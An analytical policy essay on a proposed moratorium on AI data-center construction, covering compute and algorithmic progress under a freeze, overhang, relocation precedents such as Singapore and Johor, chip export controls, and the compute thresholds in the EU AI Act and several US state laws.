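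OpenAI's existing chips give a rough upper limit on how much training it could do during a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilization, those chips could perform 1.6×10^28 FLOP in nine months, about 32 times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI would have to turn away every customer and stop all other research to use them all for training. But a tenth of the chips could provide about three times Grok 4's training compute in the same period, and 40% could provide about thirteen times as much.

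Developers can also take compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, or models from smaller companies. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. During a freeze, the richest developers could outbid everyone else for machines like these, so smaller firms and universities would probably run short first. But this could only slightly more than double the five developers' combined compute, an increase equal to roughly five months of growth.

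Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls Sanders' bill a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to pause capabilities. Purser thinks the bill might slow growth at the margins but would not stop AI development, partly because companies would build elsewhere. For a one-year freeze, she is probably right even if companies build nothing abroad, since they could offset most of the effect on their largest models by shifting existing compute to them. Her objection is weaker against a five-year freeze, because a company can quadruple its largest run's share of compute only once.

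### How much compute does a new method need?

Efficiency might not keep growing threefold a year if compute stopped growing, because researchers need compute to find and test better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much they have needed so far. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cataloged 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open models when released, and their developers had described the training in detail. He considered only pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and chose methods that the developers had adopted, or that had inspired their own, over methods that were merely famous.

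For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He calculated the operations by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained with a component missing to see what it contributed. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Some researchers gave Barnett their figures directly, and some papers did not contain enough information for an estimate.

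Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways to compute the same mathematical result, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. They could still require a lot of hardware. One method of splitting a model across many chips briefly used a cluster as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. Capping total operations at the level of GPT-2's training would have ruled out only about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so governments would need to combine them with other measures. He also concluded that export controls probably do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

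A construction freeze is far looser than either of those caps. The most compute-intensive innovation on Barnett's list, training a model to predict several words ahead instead of one, took 3.85×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do that much computation in about nine minutes. A freeze would not have put any of the 36 innovations out of a leading developer's reach, but it would limit how many experiments the developer could run at once.

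However, research is becoming more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% range 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year over the same period, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, though they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

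His headline figure of one half also doesn't show how compute use changed over time. Eight of the innovations in his table date from 2024, and all eight took more than the roughly 2×10^21 FLOP of GPT-2. A cap at that level would have blocked every recent method on the list and allowed mostly old ones. The recent methods may not have needed that much compute, though, since researchers with large clusters had little reason to use less.

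Barnett acknowledges that all of his evidence comes from a time when leading developers had plenty of compute. Scarcity might push them toward experiments that use less compute or toward different kinds of method. Published papers also leave out failed attempts, so his totals are a lower bound on what researchers used, but not on what they needed. He did not count the earlier work that each innovation built on. Some researchers omit hardware details from their papers, perhaps deliberately. Developers also tend to cite their own work (five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek), which probably exaggerates the Chinese share.

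Barnett also could not study proprietary models, whose developers work at the largest scales, or post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model with feedback and reinforcement learning. Post-training experiments have probably been cheaper, but companies are spending more on them. He counted the compute used to introduce a method and often missed the larger experiments that confirmed it. Those larger experiments are central to the case that a freeze would also slow algorithmic progress.

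### Methods that only pay off at scale

A method may help small models but not large ones, or the reverse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer and changed its modern components one at a time. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they accounted for less than a factor of ten. Even with other innovations from the literature included, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

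The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16, according to Epoch AI. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that are worth more in larger runs: the switch to transformers, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

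If this is right, part of what researchers have measured as better algorithms came from the growth of compute, which made old discoveries more valuable every year. That part would end when training runs stopped growing. Suppose efficiency triples each year and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on larger runs. During a freeze, efficiency would then grow only 1.7-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain would take 12.6 years instead of 6.3. If the share were 88%, it would take more than 50 years, though that result is more useful for showing how sensitive the calculation is than as a forecast.

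The evidence for so strong an effect is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTMs less than 10^17, so their conclusions about models trained with 10^23 rest on a very long extrapolation. They did not study post-training or test the effect of better data themselves. Epoch AI's essay also points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Its author thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. A construction freeze would not stop developers from improving their data.

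Others have found signs of the same dependence. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why testing takes so much compute in these cases. A single experiment can measure a method's benefit if it is the same at every scale, but if the benefit varies, researchers have to run the method at many scales.

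The transformer fits both Barnett's results and these, though the two seem to conflict. Inventing it took very little compute, and it became more valuable with every increase in compute. Under a freeze, developers could still test new methods at the largest scale they had already reached, which is enormous. But they would lose the extra benefit that larger runs bring, and they could not find out what works beyond that scale. Efficiency would therefore probably grow more slowly than it does now, mainly because training runs had stopped growing and less because researchers lacked the compute for experiments.

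*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats compute as the only input to research. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon.

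OpenAI had projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown delays an AI system that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The lengths of these delays are more informative than the dates. The dates assume that the trend of 2019 to 2025 would otherwise have continued, and they may be too late, since Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

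A complete freeze would slow progress more. With E constant, efficiency would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. If efficiency had been tripling annually before the freeze, it would be 4.3 times higher after three years, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, and their time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted. Because the test held methods fixed, it gives little support to the assumption that matters most for a freeze, that research progress depends on compute and hardly at all on the people, or AI systems, doing the research.

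### Customers and AI researchers

During a freeze, the same machines would have to serve customers, train models and run experiments. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so it could in theory double its compute for research by no longer serving users, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Better algorithms would ease the shortage somewhat. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold each year, and that algorithms account for about a threefold drop. The same machines could therefore answer more questions of today's difficulty every year.

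Demand for AI chips has been growing faster than supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that their rental price had risen by about 30% that year, even though companies were building data centers as quickly as they could. A freeze would raise prices further for people who use AI for ordinary work, whether or not it made the most advanced models safer. A limit on the largest training runs would leave most computing capacity available to customers.

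AI systems now do some AI research, and running them takes compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company will eventually use only 5–10% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is roughly right, a developer under a freeze would still have enough compute to run its automated researchers, but their experiments might be delayed.

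*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines a question close to whether such researchers could make up for frozen hardware. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. In its model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating only if a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvements by more than 1%, after accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find.

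The economists calculate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect has been getting stronger. By their estimate, AI's help with research would not offset a freeze that began today. It might offset more of a freeze that began in a few years, unless a shortage of compute for experiments limited it, which is a reason to start any freeze early.

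### What happens when the freeze ends

The overhang argument is the main reason some people who worry about advanced AI oppose a freeze. An overhang is progress that developers are ready to make as soon as an obstacle disappears. During a freeze, researchers would keep improving their methods, engineers would design better chips and companies would save up money. Once construction resumed, developers could quickly use all of this, and capabilities might rise faster than testers, governments and developers could handle.

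In the earlier example, compute is frozen for three years while efficiency triples annually. Effective compute would then be 27 times its starting level, compared with 3,375 times without the freeze. If developers returned to the old trend within a year after the freeze ended, their effective compute would grow about 1,900-fold in that year, instead of the usual fifteenfold.

Defenders of a freeze can correctly reply that every level of capability would arrive no earlier than it would have without one. This only partly answers the objection, which is about the speed of progress. A society that has three extra years and then faces almost three years' worth of progress in one may be better or worse prepared, depending on what it did with the extra time.

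A better reply is that nobody could build so much in a year. A gigawatt-scale data center would still take about two years, and chipmakers would have had little reason to expand their factories while their customers had nowhere to put the chips. Companies could stockpile chips, but that would be a poor investment. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a chip stored for three years would offer less than a third of the computing power that its original price could then buy. Power plants and substations keep their value much better, so a freeze that allowed their construction to continue would leave a larger overhang than one that did not.

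*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that some methods can produce larger gains in capability as compute budgets grow. A method that developers found during the freeze might therefore turn out to be much more powerful in the first large run afterwards, and nobody could have measured this beforehand. Developers would need time to test the method at each new scale, which would slow the resulting jump in capability but not make it easier to predict.

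An overhang can also mean more competitors. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall from 5×10^26 FLOP to about 2×10^25 after three years, and MIRI's estimate for catching up implies a much faster fall. While a freeze held back the leaders, other developers would close the gap, including some that publish their models for anyone to download. More companies could then race when the freeze ended. Today's capabilities would spread even without a freeze, so the freeze would be responsible only for the leaders' smaller lead. Whether that is bad depends on whether they would have used a larger lead to be careful.

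A government could reduce the jump by ending the freeze gradually, for example by approving a limited amount of new capacity each year. No moratorium now in force or before Congress provides for this, although a law ending Sanders' ban could. Even a gradual schedule for buildings would only loosely control the growth of computing power, because companies could put better chips in each new data center.

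## Would the restricted activity move elsewhere?

A freeze slows AI only if companies cannot build the same data centers somewhere else. How easily they can relocate depends on what the rule restricts. A developer can avoid a construction ban by building outside the territory it covers, but a rule on models can apply to everyone who sells in a market, and a developer can avoid that only by giving up the customers there.

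### The next county and the next state

Developers already respond to local moratoria by turning to neighboring districts with weaker rules, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a brief in favor of a national freeze. Its example is Memphis, where residents opposed a data center project and Elon Musk's xAI moved it across the state line to Mississippi. AI Now points out that the same people still breathe the same air and drink the same water.

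xAI's Mississippi project shows that a company can easily build across a state line, but it is weaker evidence that a moratorium would push data centers elsewhere. AI Now describes local opposition, not a legal ban, and xAI still has its very large Colossus sites in Memphis, so the project was probably more an expansion than a relocation.

A move of a few miles costs a developer little. The new site may use the same electric utility and construction workers, and any increase in electricity bills would be spread across the utility's whole service area. A county can therefore keep noise and exhaust farther from its residents but can do almost nothing to limit the total amount of computing. Moving to another state is harder, mainly because the developer needs a new place in a grid operator's connection queue. But developers often apply for several sites at once, so many would already have a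 second choice. Models can be trained far from their future users, so one state is nearly as good as another if both have enough power.

AI Now sees relocation as an argument for a federal moratorium, because no county can solve the problem alone and a county that blocks a project may send it to a neighboring one. This is a good answer to the objection that local bans only move data centers around the country, but it doesn't address whether a federal ban would move them abroad.

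### Singapore's pause and Malaysia's boom

Singapore is the most useful precedent, because its pause covered a whole country and lasted about three years. The government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing the growth of data centers. The country's Economic Development Board gives their heavy use of land, water and energy as the reason. Officials confirmed the pause publicly only at the end of 2020 and lifted it in January 2022, according to DCD's *After the moratorium*. Companies still completed some existing projects and expansions during the pause, as Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports.

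The rules that followed kept growth slow. In July 2022 the government invited proposals for efficient data centers that would also benefit the economy. It received more than 20 and chose four, which shared about 80 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). In May 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more over the next few years, with another 200 for operators that use green energy. Singapore then had 1.4 gigawatts in more than 70 data centers, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. A year later, the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield counted only 1 gigawatt, according to Caillavet's *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand* (2025). Because counting methods differ so much, comparing one source's figure from before the pause with another's from after it would be misleading.

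Meanwhile, data centers spread quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. w.media's *Johor* puts its capacity at 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 and more than 1,500 by 2024, but the later figure includes sites under construction or in early planning, so far less was running. Capacity in operation still grew by an average of 145% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*, which compounds to almost 90-fold from a tiny base. All of Malaysia had about 1,025 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Newpages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*.

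DC Byte (2024), a firm that tracks the data center industry, also found rapid growth on the Indonesian island of Batam after 2019. Batam is still well behind Johor. A report described in w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* compared Batam's development to Johor's initial phase.

The ratings agency Moody's said that Malaysia had benefited directly from Singapore's moratorium, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024). Most analysts treat the moratorium as one cause among several. White & Case agrees that it redirected projects to Malaysia, but also credits tax incentives, cheap land and a fast track that cut the wait for an electricity connection from three or four years to one. A Cushman & Wakefield executive quoted by Retalk Asia (2024) cited spillover from Singapore, low costs and the speed of local developers.

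The timing also suggests that the pause does not explain most of the boom. More than a year after the pause began, Johor had only 10 megawatts of capacity, although some delay is natural when data centers take years to build. In 2025, long after the pause ended, Johor's operating capacity rose by 53%, compared with about 6–8% in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to PRC Magazine's *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion*. Singapore's continued rationing may have contributed to that difference. But Malaysia has about 2.1 gigawatts under construction and another 4 planned, several times as much as Singapore has in total, and a crowded city-state could not have found the land and power for most of it under any policy. Demand was also rising across Asia Pacific, where the development pipeline reached a record 26.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 (Foo, 2026, *Asia Pacific's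 Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*).

The pause therefore probably affected where the first large sites went more than how much the region eventually built. AI construction would be harder to keep from moving than that history suggests. Singapore has kept much of the work that requires quick responses to local users, but a company can train a model anywhere with enough power. Singapore's government also expected to rely on foreign capacity. The four projects it chose in 2023 were to link their computing with data centers abroad.

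### Amsterdam and Dublin

Europe's best-known pauses provide less evidence of relocation. Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019 and resumed about a year later, under new rules that confined data centers to certain areas, set efficiency standards and limited total growth. A large data center takes longer than a year to build, so the pause probably removed little capacity. Meta later planned a huge site at Zeewolde, in the province to the east, but Amsterdam's pause may have had nothing to do with that choice. In February 2022, during the dispute over that project, the Dutch government temporarily halted approvals for the largest data centers nationwide. It later made the restriction permanent, except in two northern areas. A national government can thus block relocation within the country after a local pause, as AI Now wants the United States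 to do.

In Dublin, limited grid capacity restricted new data centers. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the conditions for connecting to the grid in November 2021, and the grid operator soon indicated that data centers in the Dublin area could expect no new connections until about 2028. Data centers that already had connections or contracts kept expanding. According to official statistics, data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Those figures measure national electricity use, not Dublin's capacity, but they show that growth can continue for years after new approvals stop. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows new data centers to connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

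### Could American construction move abroad?

An American freeze would displace far more computing than Singapore's did. Most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, and no other region could quickly absorb that market's growth. Foo reports that Asia Pacific had 4.8 gigawatts under construction in mid-2026 and had opened about 1.4 gigawatts in six months. In her Asterisk essay against Sanders' bill, Purser cites a projection that the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. By comparison, OpenAI's capacity alone grew by 1.7 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025. Foreign builders would respond to the new demand, but their sites would take time to finish, so relocation would offset a long freeze much more than a short one.

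Some likely destinations have become less attractive. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 7, 2026. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a threatening video that showed the site of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate project in the Emirates. Companies might still prefer that risk to not building at all. Purser worries that they would go to places with weaker environmental standards, and that the United States would lose the influence it has when data centers are on its own soil.

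### The export clause in Sanders' bill

Sanders's bill addresses this problem with export controls. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of certain computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would apply to hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models "at scale", including chips, networking equipment and storage as well as complete computers. It would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

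Probably no country has every law on that list, and the United States would not have them all either when the clause took effect. At first, companies could not install American AI chips in a new data center in the United States or legally send them to one abroad. If the government could enforce this, a national construction ban would come close to a worldwide freeze on the hardware that most frontier developers use. No state or local moratorium guards against relocation nearly as strongly.

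The clause also has no end date of its own. Congress could end the construction ban at home while the export ban continued for every country that had not passed similar laws. Purser objects that the United States would be using its influence over chips to impose domestic priorities, many of them unrelated to AI safety, on unwilling partners. She supports aggressive export controls, but wants them separate from these conditions. A narrower clause that required only safety review would address most of that objection, but not her other concern that long-lasting controls encourage countries to develop their own chips.

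### How chip controls worked in 2026

The clause would depend on the Commerce Department, which enforces current chip controls and had a mixed record in 2026. The year's largest potential flow of chips to China was legal. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so the approved chips had more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate.

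None of the approved H200s had shipped to China by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. China was restricting the imports itself, so for the first half of the year it did more than the US to keep those chips out. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August after China loosened its block, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, although most of the chips they had licenses for had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments.

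Sanders' clause would leave less room for such approvals, because it requires the department to "prohibit" exports and does not provide for licenses. But someone would have to decide which foreign laws were "comparable", and an administration that wanted to allow chip sales could interpret the term broadly.

The US government can be slow to act even when it suspects a violation. In 2024, it began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, when it also listed several affiliates and a firm owned by Alibaba. Exporters now need a license to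 supply any of the seven listed entities, and the department will normally refuse, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

Megaspeed says it has acted lawfully (RTTNews, *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe*, 2026), and investigations in both countries were continuing in late November (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The US government took about as long to move from suspecting Megaspeed to blacklisting it as a company takes to build a large data center.

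### Renting restricted chips

Chinese companies could rent advanced AI chips in other countries' data centers instead of smuggling them, and for several years this seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this business made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the world's largest importers of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. It now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business.

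On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule targeting the practice, and it took effect three days later. Companies now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

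This is a low threshold. 750 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. They would draw about 1.1 megawatts, while Sanders' equipment test starts above 20 megawatts. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner begins renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

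The rule still leaves ways to rent chips. BIS will consider license applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. The threshold applies to one data center or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might be able to rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, though these would be much less useful for a single large training run than for serving customers. The government's authority over remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to grant it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress is considering another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

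Sanders' clause does not mention renting. A ban on exports for AI use would stop new chips from reaching foreign data centers, but companies could still rent the chips already there. Commerce might try to treat a new rental as a "transfer", but judging by the argument over the November rule, the data centers' owners would probably challenge that.

Current policy is also meant to keep chips away from one rival, not to stop American companies from building abroad. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporters report the transactions. Microsoft could therefore respond to a construction ban at home by building in Johor, Malaysia. To prevent that, the government would have to police its own largest technology companies in nearly every country, which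 is a much bigger task.

### Rules that follow the customer

The EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models, avoids much of this problem. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer can't avoid these duties by moving a training run from Texas to Malaysia. American and Chinese companies take on the same duties when they sell in the EU, so the Act doesn't put European firms at a disadvantage to them there.

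The EU's leverage over developers is access to its customers, and developers can decide that this access is not worth the trouble of complying. In 2024 Meta's license for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. European law would also have little effect on a company that kept a model for its own use or sold it only outside the EU, even if someone used the model to attack a European hospital's computers. A ban on data center construction, by contrast, limits new domestic computing capacity no matter where a model's customers live, but it has no effect on foreign models sold in the country.

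Open-weight models are also hard to restrict across borders. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware. The EU can regulate a company that releases weights in Europe, but it has little power over a developer with no business there, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That lag may have changed since then, and benchmark scores can make a model trained on a stronger model's output look more capable than it is. If the lag is still close to three months, a rule that kept a dangerous closed model off the market would delay public access to a comparable model by only about that long. The delay could be longer if governments also persuaded open-weight developers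 to hold back their most capable models.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

A related argument is that Chinese companies could overtake American ones even if the American companies stayed and obeyed the rules. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous can still prefer that American companies reach it first, because a Chinese government with more capable systems could gain a military advantage and would have less reason to negotiate. On this view, a unilateral freeze gives up the lead and gets nothing in return. Purser, who shares many of Sanders' concerns about AI, calls America's lead "narrow" and does not want to give it up to meet Sanders' conditions.

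How much the United States would lose by restraint depends on the size of its lead. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If efficiency triples every year, a complete one-year freeze on American computing would delay the frontier by about seven months, and a three-year freeze would delay it by nearly two years. These estimates are high, because American companies could move spare capacity into training. Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress, since developers can learn from published methods and train on the output of leading models. And China has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. A short American pause would probably narrow the lead without ending it, but one that lasted until Congress had passed everything on Sanders' list might end it.

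Export controls could help preserve the US lead during a pause, but China is becoming less dependent on American chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips already dominate the domestic market. Beijing blocked the H200 for months, which suggests that it will accept some loss of computing power to become more independent. Controls therefore seem more valuable for a slowdown in the next few years than for one that begins later.

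Many people who want slower AI answer that the slowdown should be conditional or negotiated. Sanders' findings quote two AI company heads who take this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The United States could commit to limits that took effect only when China adopted similar ones and ended if China broke them. China might accept if its leaders also feared losing control of AI, or expected to lose a race in which they had much less computing power. Either an informal deal or a full treaty would require each side to check what the other was doing. Critics can fairly doubt that they would manage this, but that differs from the objection that the United States would be giving up its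 lead for nothing.

Sanders' bill departs from the approach of the executives it quotes. Its construction ban would begin immediately, whatever other countries did. The export clause gives them an incentive to pass a particular set of laws rather than to slow down. Even if China agreed to stop training larger models, it would not qualify for American chips until it had laws on matters such as job displacement and electricity bills.

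## What do the compute thresholds and reporting rules now in law require?

The European Union and California already attach legal duties to models trained with very large amounts of compute, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Unlike a moratorium, these laws allow a company to build any data center and train any model, but once a model passes the threshold, its developer must assess the dangers and tell the public or a government about them.

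| Law | Trigger | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
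| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

In the three states, most of the duties and all of these fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### How a developer counts the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The usual approximation is:

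training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

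For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, whereas counting all of them would give 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above it.

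Counting training tokens can leave out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model writes many answers and learns from only some of them. A developer can avoid this undercount by calculating compute from its records of chips and running time instead.

The laws also differ on which compute a developer must count. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The state laws list the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but do not mention synthetic data. If a company used 3×10^25 FLOP to generate training text with an older model and 8×10^25 FLOP to train a new model on that text, the total would be above 10^26 FLOP by the European method but might be below it by the state laws' method.

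### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack, as the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

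The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, according to the Commission's *Article 51*. The heavier duties can therefore still apply to a model below the compute threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to produce it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is this early because developers allocate computing resources in advance. The notice for a planned frontier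 run could therefore be due before training starts.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it sends the notice, using "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). For example, it might show that a large training run produced a surprisingly weak model. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the heavier duties continue to apply if the Commission rejects its arguments.

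The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and gained its main enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine the developer. It can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the European market. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

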